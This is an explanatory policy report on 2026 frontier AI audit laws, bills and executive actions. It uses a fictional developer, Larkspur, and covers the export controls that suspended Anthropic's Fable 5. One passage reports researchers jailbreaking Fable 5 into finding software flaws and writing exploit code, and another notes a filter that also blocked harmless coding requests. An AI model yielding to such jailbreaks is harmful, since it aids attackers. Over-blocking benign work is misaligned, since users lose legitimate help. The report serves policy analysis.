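A first-level audit would cost about as much as 9 to 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips at their 2022 price. That is trivial for a company that buys chips by the tens of thousands, but it could be enough to stop a release by a university group or a small company that gives its models away.

The paper that Ball co-wrote doesn't settle how to treat such developers. It is mainly about closed models, and Brundage and colleagues say that only some of their framework applies to open-weight ones. Still, its definitions suggest which open-weight developers might need audits. The best open-weight models lag by about four months, well within the one-year limit for frontier AI. But Brundage and colleagues give the example of requiring second-level audits for companies that have recently come within three months of the best models. By these thresholds, most open-weight developers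 would need only the cheaper first-level audit, and those more than a year behind would need none.

Some of the work would also be easier, because once the weights are public, an auditor can run tests without the developer's permission and without the developer seeing the questions. Claims about safeguards would matter less, because users can remove them. The auditor's main task would be to find out what the model can do without safeguards before it is released, while the developer can still withhold it.

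## Which laws and bills require audits?

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers, starting in 2028. California and New York require developers to disclose how they manage the worst risks, but not to hire an outside auditor. Several bills in Congress would go further, though none had become law by early December 2026. The bills differ most in what happens when a check finds a problem.

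### The measures compared

Many of these measures apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. It would take 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips almost four months to do that much arithmetic, running at full speed on 16-bit numbers. Those chips would cost about $340 million at 2022 prices, so most small developers already fall below the limit. Some measures also set a revenue or spending threshold.

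| Measure | Whom it covers | What outsiders check | Who does the checking | Start and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties for developers above $500 million in annual revenue | Nothing | No one | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Nothing | No one | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above $500 million in revenue | Compliance with the state's safeguards, every year | Independent auditors | Law; audits from 2028 |
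| California SB 813 | New frontier models | Potential risks | Private verifiers that a state agency designates | Law; agency to designate verifiers by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Firms that sell AI audits | Nothing, but auditors must register | No one | Law; registry due by 1 January 2029 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations | The model's dangerous abilities | Department of Energy | Senate bill |
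| Great American AI Act | Developers above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety practices, twice a year | Private verifiers that CAISI certifies | Draft; the FRONTIER Act took over its safety rules |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Whether the developer follows its safety framework | An auditor the developer hires | House bill |
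| FRONTIER Act, ongoing assessment | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough | A verifier the developer hires from those the Commerce Department licenses | House bill |
| American AI Security Act | The models that Commerce rules would define | Help with cyberattacks and weapons | National Security Agency | House bill |

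### What the states require

Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary developer, used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train its new model. Over the past three years it has earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI development, so it exceeds every size limit in the table.

Under California's SB 53, Larkspur must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The law also protects employees who disclose safety concerns. But Larkspur doesn't have to let anyone check its claim that only 12 employees can copy the model's weights. New York's RAISE Act also relies on disclosure and incident reports, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. An earlier version of the bill also required outside audits, but the final law does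 not.

Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires an independent auditor to check each year from 2028 whether Larkspur is complying with the state's safeguards for frontier AI. If those safeguards include Larkspur's promised limit on access to its model weights, a competent auditor should find the 300 accounts that can actually copy the weights.

California has since started to build a supply of auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, signed two more bills (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Under SB 813, a state agency must designate independent verification organisations, the kind of private body that Ball favours, to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors and bars unregistered firms from selling the AI audits it covers.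 Designating verifiers and registering auditors does not by itself require developers to hire them, but it would make a later mandate easier to carry out.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois law, according to *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, which receives money from Google. Both companies also took part in the negotiations over the bill. Rebecca Kern, a reporter who covers AI policy, told Broadband Breakfast that a federal bill modelled on the Illinois and New York laws would meet less resistance from industry because the companies had already helped shape the requirements.

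Their support shows that big developers think they can tolerate annual audits. It is much weaker evidence of how demanding the audits will be. Both companies already give outside evaluators access on terms the companies negotiated, so a mandate would probably be a bigger change for competitors that have not done so.

### Testing by the government

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed that the government do the testing itself. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require Larkspur to give the Department of Energy whatever it needed for its tests, including the model's code, training data and weights. Government testers would then attack the model with methods at least as strong as those they expected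 from real attackers, and send Larkspur a report on the risks.

Larkspur could not release the model, even as a free download, unless it was complying with the programme. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. But Larkspur would only have to take part, because the bill sets no standard that a model must meet before release. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, covering standards, certification and licences. It would also have to develop options for government control, possibly including nationalisation, in case tests suggested that superintelligence was likely to arise.

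The Department of Energy has secure computers and experience with classified research, which most private auditors lack. Its tests could disprove Larkspur's claim about biological weapons, but probably not the claim about who can copy the weights. Giving the department the weights would also create another copy that someone could steal.

A newer House bill comes closer to giving officials a veto. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, the New York Republican behind the Remote Access Security Act, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the National Security Agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to review a model before release. Larkspur would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it anyway if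 the government missed its deadline.

Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He has a point about clearances, because a tester who can't see classified information about weapons may not recognise a model's most dangerous answers. His argument about capacity is weaker, since the government is short of AI specialists too.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

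Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published their draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo an audit every six months by private verifiers certified by CAISI, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also have required them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

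The draft covered so many subjects, including school curricula and research funding, that it could have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its sponsors therefore split it up (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules for developers became a separate House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party.

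The FRONTIER Act would change which companies have to hire an outside auditor. A young company that had earned $80 million and spent $1.5 billion over three years would have been too small for the June draft to cover, but the Act would require it to have an annual audit. This is sensible, because a company can build a dangerous model before it has many customers. Larkspur is big enough to need both the audit and a continuing assessment by a licensed verifier.

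The annual auditor, who must have access to the relevant staff, records and systems, would check whether Larkspur had followed its own framework. If the framework allowed only 12 employees to copy the weights and the auditor found 300 accounts that could do so, the auditor would report the breach. The bill makes it illegal for Larkspur to depart from its framework, so the government could seek a fine of up to $1 million for each day the breach continued.

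Larkspur could avoid that finding by rewriting its framework to allow 300 accounts. It would have to publish a justification for a significant change, but the auditor would have no breach to report. The verifier's job is to assess whether 300 accounts are too many. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for every framework. The verifier's review and these minimums answer much of the objection that an audit grades a company against its own rules.

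### How safe is safe enough?

The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

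Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 1% chance each year that Larkspur's model will contribute to a cyberattack costing $50 billion. The expected loss is $500 million a year. If customers gain $2 billion a year from the model, it passes. At a 5% chance, the expected loss is $2.5 billion and the model fails.

Nobody can estimate the chance of such an attack precisely enough to tell 1% from 5%. Larkspur would also supply much of the evidence about benefits, and the test allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. That may be reasonable for a model that helps hospitals repair their software, but the people who benefit from a model may not be the ones it endangers. The Commerce Department could narrow the verifiers' discretion through its rules on methods.

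### What happens after a bad report

A verifier would have to report on Larkspur at least every six months. It would send each report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so Larkspur couldn't persuade it to soften the final report before officials saw it. The company would have 14 days to say what it planned to fix, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the plan was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Larkspur would publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the report with any sensitive details removed.

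The bill does not itself require Larkspur to follow the verifier's recommendations. It tells the Commerce Department to write rules on when correction is mandatory, but does not list any cases. The bill also does not make Larkspur wait for the verifier before releasing a model, so Larkspur could publish its own risk assessment and release the model on the same day, a few weeks after the verifier's last visit.

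Officials could stop a model only in an emergency. If the verifier concluded that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a new finding, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Larkspur could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking the order could cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

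This power may be broader than it looks. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", but a risk can be present today even if the harm is years away. Read literally, the definition would cover almost any model with a catastrophic risk. A court would probably interpret "imminent" more narrowly, but Congress could remove the doubt with a better definition.

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but has the opposite worry. Its statement on the bill's introduction asked Congress to let the government push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent (Fathom, 2026). On 19 November Trahan outlined revisions that would let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, which would give them an option between a critical report and an emergency shutdown.

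### Can the verifiers be trusted?

Larkspur would choose and pay its own verifier. The FRONTIER Act relies on licensing to stop it from picking a lenient one. A verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and the Commerce Department would have to revoke its licence if the models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier could keep its licence if it had found the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

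The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A merely careless verifier could lose its licence but would not have to pay the victims. Without some protection, few organisations would take the work, since one successful lawsuit could bankrupt them. But Congress could have capped damages or required insurance instead, which would have given verifiers more reason to be careful.

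The rules for the annual auditor are looser. It doesn't need a licence, but it must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on the result. For companies smaller than Larkspur, this less supervised auditor might be the only outsider that ever examines them.

### How soon the checks would start

If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 January 2027, the Commerce Department would have until 30 June to write the main rules. Larkspur would have to hire its first annual auditor by 1 January 2028, the year the Illinois audits begin. It would also have to hire a verifier within a year of Commerce first licensing one with spare capacity. If Commerce issued that licence in October 2027, Larkspur might not hire a verifier until October 2028, and the first report might not arrive until April 2029, more than two years after the bill became law.

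The size limits could also become outdated, because the bill lets the Commerce Department raise them but not lower them. As developers learn to train better models with less computing power, some dangerous models may take fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and only Congress could extend the rules to cover them.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal law on 2 June, two days before the House draft. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces the proposal and criticises it provision by provision. Khan works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

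OpenAI accepts annual audits of large developers. It would also require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, once CAISI has enough expertise and staff. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If CAISI told a developer that its model still helped people make biological weapons, the developer could release it anyway, as long as it disclosed the finding and its response. The developer could also release the model without an evaluation result if CAISI missed a legal deadline because it was short of staff or computers.

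Khan argues that this makes a mandatory evaluation close to advisory. Publicity and the threat of lawsuits may be enough for most problems, but neither can undo a catastrophe. The deadline makes this worse, because the check is weakest when CAISI is busiest. Khan suggests a limited extension when CAISI runs late, instead of automatic permission. That would be a good compromise, since an open-ended delay would let officials block a model by not finishing the evaluation.

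Khan also asks why private firms should do the audits. The country has only about five frontier developers, so the government could assess them directly without depending on them for fees. But that would make CAISI even more important, and Khan thinks it would be hard to hire experts away from well-paid industry jobs with the roughly $100 million a year that the June draft implied. It might work better for officials to test for weapons risks that require classified knowledge and for private auditors to inspect the companies.

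Another criticism is that companies could influence what counts as dangerous, even if officials sign the final standard. OpenAI wants CAISI to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI, but there is no agreed way to measure it. CAISI would develop the methods with AI developers and rely partly on their data. Khan recommends publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final wording to the public body.

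The blueprint also leaves "severe risk" undefined, although several of its duties depend on the term. Khan compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which four years later still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. The FRONTIER Act, published a month after Khan's criticism, is clearer. It defines catastrophic risk with numbers and lists the incidents that a developer must report within 72 hours, including theft of a model's weights and loss of control over it. It also lets officials see what a company has removed from a published report. But it gives the government only 180 days to write rules for a kind of assessment that barely exists.

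Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed giving officials more power through a testing system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The two companies agree that outsiders should check their work but disagree about whether a bad result should keep a model off the market. OpenAI's position has since become more urgent, and in September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, announced that the company was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements.

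### Would audits favour the biggest companies?

Khan compares the requirements in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the leading companies. Whether the requirements protect those companies depends on where Congress sets the limits and who pays.

The direct cost of the FRONTIER Act's audits looks small. Three annual audits would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate for the most basic audit. A developer just large enough to be covered would have spent at least $1 billion on AI over the same period, so the audits would add less than 0.2%. A university group would almost certainly be exempt. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill has no minimum revenue, but it would still cover only developers with enough computing power to reach 10²⁶ operations.

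Delay is a bigger concern. A company that reached the lower limit after the bill's first year would have only 90 days to hire an annual auditor, even if OpenAI and Google had already booked the best ones. Developers don't have to hire a licensed verifier until at least one has room for a client, but the annual audit requirement has no such exception. Congress could give small developers more time when they can show that no qualified auditor is available.

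### Too weak, or too strong?

An audit law that can't stop a release relies on embarrassment, lawsuits and fines. These pressures are likely to work when a company has neglected something cheap to fix. Larkspur, for example, would probably remove 288 unnecessary accounts before the summary came out. The same pressures are less likely to work when a fix would delay a product worth billions, particularly if the company thinks a competitor will release a similar model first.

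Others fear that audits could become licences in practice. If a bad report led government buyers and insurers to refuse to deal with Larkspur, or if officials hinted at an emergency order, the company might not dare to release the model even though the law allowed it. Ball makes a similar complaint about informal White House pressure on Anthropic.

The FRONTIER Act guards against some of this. Larkspur would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before developing or releasing a frontier model. This resembles a licence, but the statement mainly identifies the company and its owners, and the bill would not require the government to approve the model. The emergency order would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A written order that a court can review is much safer for the company than a phone call from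 the White House, provided Congress tightens the definition of "imminent".

### Proposals for licences

Beier and MacCarthy want Congress to go further and require a government licence for every frontier model. An approved independent auditor would examine Larkspur's model against standards from a neutral body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The standards would initially cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Serious violations would carry civil and criminal penalties.

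The government would have a fixed time to object after receiving the audit, and if it did nothing, the model would count as approved. Beier and MacCarthy borrow this from American merger law, under which companies notify the government of a large merger and can usually complete it once a waiting period ends. Khan criticises the same default in OpenAI's blueprint, but under Beier and MacCarthy's proposal, officials who finished their review on time could refuse approval. A short-staffed agency would still approve models without proper review, so the value of a licence would depend on the people reviewing the audits.

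Their proposal also covers whoever provides a model to the public, which would stop companies from arguing about whether they are developers or distributors. But a rule that applied only once a model was released to the public would leave out models that companies use only internally, which the FRONTIER Act covers.

Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has outlined a much broader system of federal charters. AI companies would have to renew their charters every ten years, and companies worth at least $1 billion would need congressional approval, according to Broadband Breakfast. The government would test high-risk systems in isolated facilities before release, and inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. Having Congress vote on individual companies would invite lobbying and political favours. Giving the decision to a technical agency would reduce that danger but not remove it.

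Audits have a better chance of becoming law than licences. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already supported outside auditing. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that AVERI, the institute Brundage founded, wants audits for all frontier developers.

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December. At the end of November, the sponsors were still rewriting the bill, partly so that it would not override stronger state laws, and had not released the new text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

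Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so an audit law would still need some Republican support. It would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and he prefers the voluntary audits in the accord he signed with AI companies in September.

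## How has the executive branch reviewed and restricted AI models in 2026?

While Congress debated audits, the Trump administration began controlling AI models through private requests, voluntary testing and export controls. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order disclaiming any mandatory licensing of AI. On 12 June, his administration imposed controls that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. It lifted them 18 days later. The administration can act much faster than an auditor, but it has shown outsiders little of its evidence and has kept its rules for later models secret.

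### From private pressure to a voluntary review

In the spring of 2026, the White House informally pressed Anthropic over who could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had held back because of its hacking ability. According to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, officials were annoyed that Anthropic had widened access without telling them. They objected in particular to SK Telecom, a South Korean company they claimed had ties to China. Anthropic cut off SK Telecom as soon as the White House asked.

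By early May, officials were considering a mandatory review of models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the plan at one point allowed 90 days for each review, and National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) mentions disagreements inside the administration over timing. The administration dropped that version, and Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, offers a voluntary review of up to 30 days.

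Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer building a model that is good at hacking can ask the government whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. If the model is covered, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The developer can also decline to take part.

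The order says that advanced AI strengthens the country but raises new security concerns, and that the United States leads the field partly because it refuses to overregulate. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) emphasises defending government computer systems. Victoria Espinel, who heads a trade group for major software and AI companies, welcomed the voluntary approach, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026).

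The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out several gaps in the order. Major developers can refuse to take part, 30 days may be too short to find a problem, and the order relies on existing funding. The tests also cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might never qualify for review.

### CAISI tests models but does not decide

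CAISI was already evaluating models before release. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it early access to their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements with it. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

The June order doesn't mention CAISI. It has the NSA decide which models are covered and has officials consult the Commerce Department through CAISI's parent agency. The NSA is a sensible choice for classified hacking tests, but Transformer calls CAISI the part of government that knows most about AI. CAISI's work also covers biological and chemical weapons, which the order leaves out.

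CAISI is also in a weak position, with a small budget and no permanent basis in law. Earlier in 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job of director after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the post. Chris Fall replaced him. Burns's experience may make other experts hesitate to leave well-paid jobs in industry.

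Outsiders can't easily judge how thorough CAISI's assessments are. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing.

### What the documents show about the June shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few partners working on cyber defence.

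Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The letter required a licence to export either model or transfer it "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026). Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), also based on a copy of the letter, says Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

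Americans could in principle have kept using Fable 5. But the rule took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to tell an American in Ohio from a French student visiting the state, so it switched off both models for everyone. Joshua Achiam, an AI researcher quoted in Transformer, worried that the dispute could make it normal to check people's citizenship before letting them use software.

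Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the exploit code. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they didn't already have. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and Rasser wrote in late July, in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), that it was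 still unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims.

Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, when he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He wrote in his letter that talks with the company had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

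By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. Lutnick's public explanation was vaguer and gave other developers little guidance on how to avoid the same treatment. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

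### What people say happened behind the scenes

The following details come from press reports, many of them based on unnamed sources. According to Transformer's summary of those reports, Commerce and CAISI tested Fable 5 before its release, and no one told Anthropic to hold it back. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, later mentioned his researchers' finding on a previously scheduled call with officials. The government then gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models. When Lutnick imposed the controls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly said that the company could no longer keep the model available, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If that exchange took place, the government intended the rule about foreigners to cause a total shutdown.

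Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, gave a different account of the decision at a House hearing in July. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", and he named CAISI as the body that assesses those risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role. He also said that the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review licence applications, did not have to approve is-informed letters.

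Kessler's account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. The company says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is unclear what risk justified the letter. Anthropic may be overstating CAISI's view, or CAISI may have reached it only after the letter went out. Publishing even a summary of the assessment would help settle this.

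Hostility towards Anthropic may also have played a part. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity. He argues that the process was bad even if the government's technical case was sound, because no one had a trusted way to check Amazon's claim or to choose a proportionate response.

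### When does using a model count as an export?

The June letter cited two legal powers. The 2018 Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce had never used this power, according to an expert cited by Reuters. A BIS regulation also lets officials require a licence when an item might reach a foreign military intelligence service. The letter required a licence only for exports, reexports and transfers, so Commerce had to treat the use of a model as one of these.

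The government's case is strongest when a foreign employee works directly with the model's weights. An Anthropic engineer who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, for example, would receive the technology itself, and the deemed-export rule would probably treat this as an export to India. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* accepts that access to the weights is probably a release of technology.

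When an office worker in Toronto types a question into Fable 5, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and he receives only the answer. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies had relied on those opinions for years, and they were still on the BIS website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

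Commerce could reply that a user can extract much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic often warns about this. Harvard Law Review compares the problem to ordinary software. Programmers write software in source code, but computers run it as object code, which people generally can't read. An expert can laboriously recover the source code from the object code, but the deemed-export rule still doesn't cover object code. If being able to recover source code this way doesn't turn access into an export, being able to distill a model probably doesn't either.

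Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This theory would target dangerous answers more precisely. But the letter restricted whole models and did not name any controlled items that the models' answers might help someone develop.

The letter was also much broader than the danger it cited. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreign persons everywhere, so civilians in countries such as Norway also lost access.

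*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the government's case. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and if officials think a dangerous ability is about to spread, the cautious response is to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. This is a good reason for the government to have an emergency power, but a weaker reason to stretch an export law to cover every user of a chatbot.

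The courts may never settle the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later and could now argue that the court has nothing left to decide.

Congress could settle the question instead. The ENFORCE Act, first proposed in the House in 2024, would explicitly allow export controls on AI systems that pose serious national security risks. The Remote Access Security Act would extend those controls to cover use over a network. Together, the bills would give an order like the one in June a much stronger legal basis and make it easier to issue another.

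### Foreign staff, foreign customers and published weights

The letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers, but the rule exempts immigrants who have become citizens or permanent residents. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that such a ban shuts most engineers at American labs out of their own models, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading labs were born abroad. That figure includes the exempt immigrants, so it overstates the effect. A lab could still lose people it can't quickly replace.

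The ban also hurt cybersecurity defenders. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to lift it. At a G7 summit that week, President Emmanuel Macron of France said it was good that the United States recognised AI's dangers but called the decision "in some regards strictly nationalist". According to Transformer, the G7 leaders reportedly discussed a scheme to guarantee their countries future access to such models.

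Export controls can't do much about open-weight models, because American rules exempt published software and no one can recall the copies. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that even the control-list entry for model weights that came with Biden's AI Diffusion Rule did not cover open-weight models. The government could in theory stop an American developer from publishing a model's weights, but it could not stop a Chinese developer.

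The day after Fable 5 became unavailable, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that customers anywhere could run it. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was no coincidence. Z.ai can't have built the model overnight, so at most it adjusted its schedule and marketing. But a bank in Brazil, for example, now has a reason to prefer a model that Washington can't switch off, even if it is slightly worse.

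### Is the voluntary review really voluntary?

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step. The limited release lasted two weeks, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser describe it as an extension of the restrictions on Anthropic, but OpenAI was following a request, not a legal order. OpenAI may have seen little difference between the two, because Anthropic had just lost its best products.

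Kessler practically confirmed this in July. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, questioned whether the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in Trump's order.

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing. Commerce keeps its powers under other laws, so officials can call the review voluntary and still impose export controls. Taking part does not protect a developer from those controls. Anthropic faced them even though it had worked with the government to test Fable 5 before its release. After the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government over which partners could use Mythos 5.

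The administration finished the detailed framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in September. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare on 13 October, Conner (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system. The public still did not know which models it covered, who could read it or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing could do real harm, because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before release.

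Some secrecy is reasonable, since the details of a hacking test could help an attacker. De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models and can keep its test methods classified, but she wants it to publish the thresholds that trigger a review, as it does with chips and encryption. Developers could then aim just below the thresholds, as Nvidia did with its H20 chip. But if the thresholds are secret, developers can't tell whether they need a review, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat similar models alike.

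### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

The accord is a change from the administration's 2025 Action Plan, which asked for government testing but no outside audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. If Larkspur signed and then refused to show the auditor its access logs, it might face bad publicity or the president's anger, but none of the fines in the FRONTIER Act.

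In October, the Federation of American Scientists proposed ways to strengthen the June order in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), arguing that the country should not accept AI's results purely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

### How this compares with audits required by law

The administration's greatest advantage is speed. Lutnick's letter took effect on arrival, whereas the first verifier's report under the FRONTIER Act might not appear until 2029. Routine audits would also have been of little use against the Amazon jailbreak, which researchers found within days of Fable 5's release. Congress could have both speed and fair procedure, because the FRONTIER Act would combine regular checks with an emergency order.

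Safety audits and export controls handle evidence differently. An auditor has to write down what it tested, what it found and how confident it is. Anthropic had to infer the government's concerns from conversations and another company's report. Six days after the shutdown, House members questioned this new use of export controls in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026).

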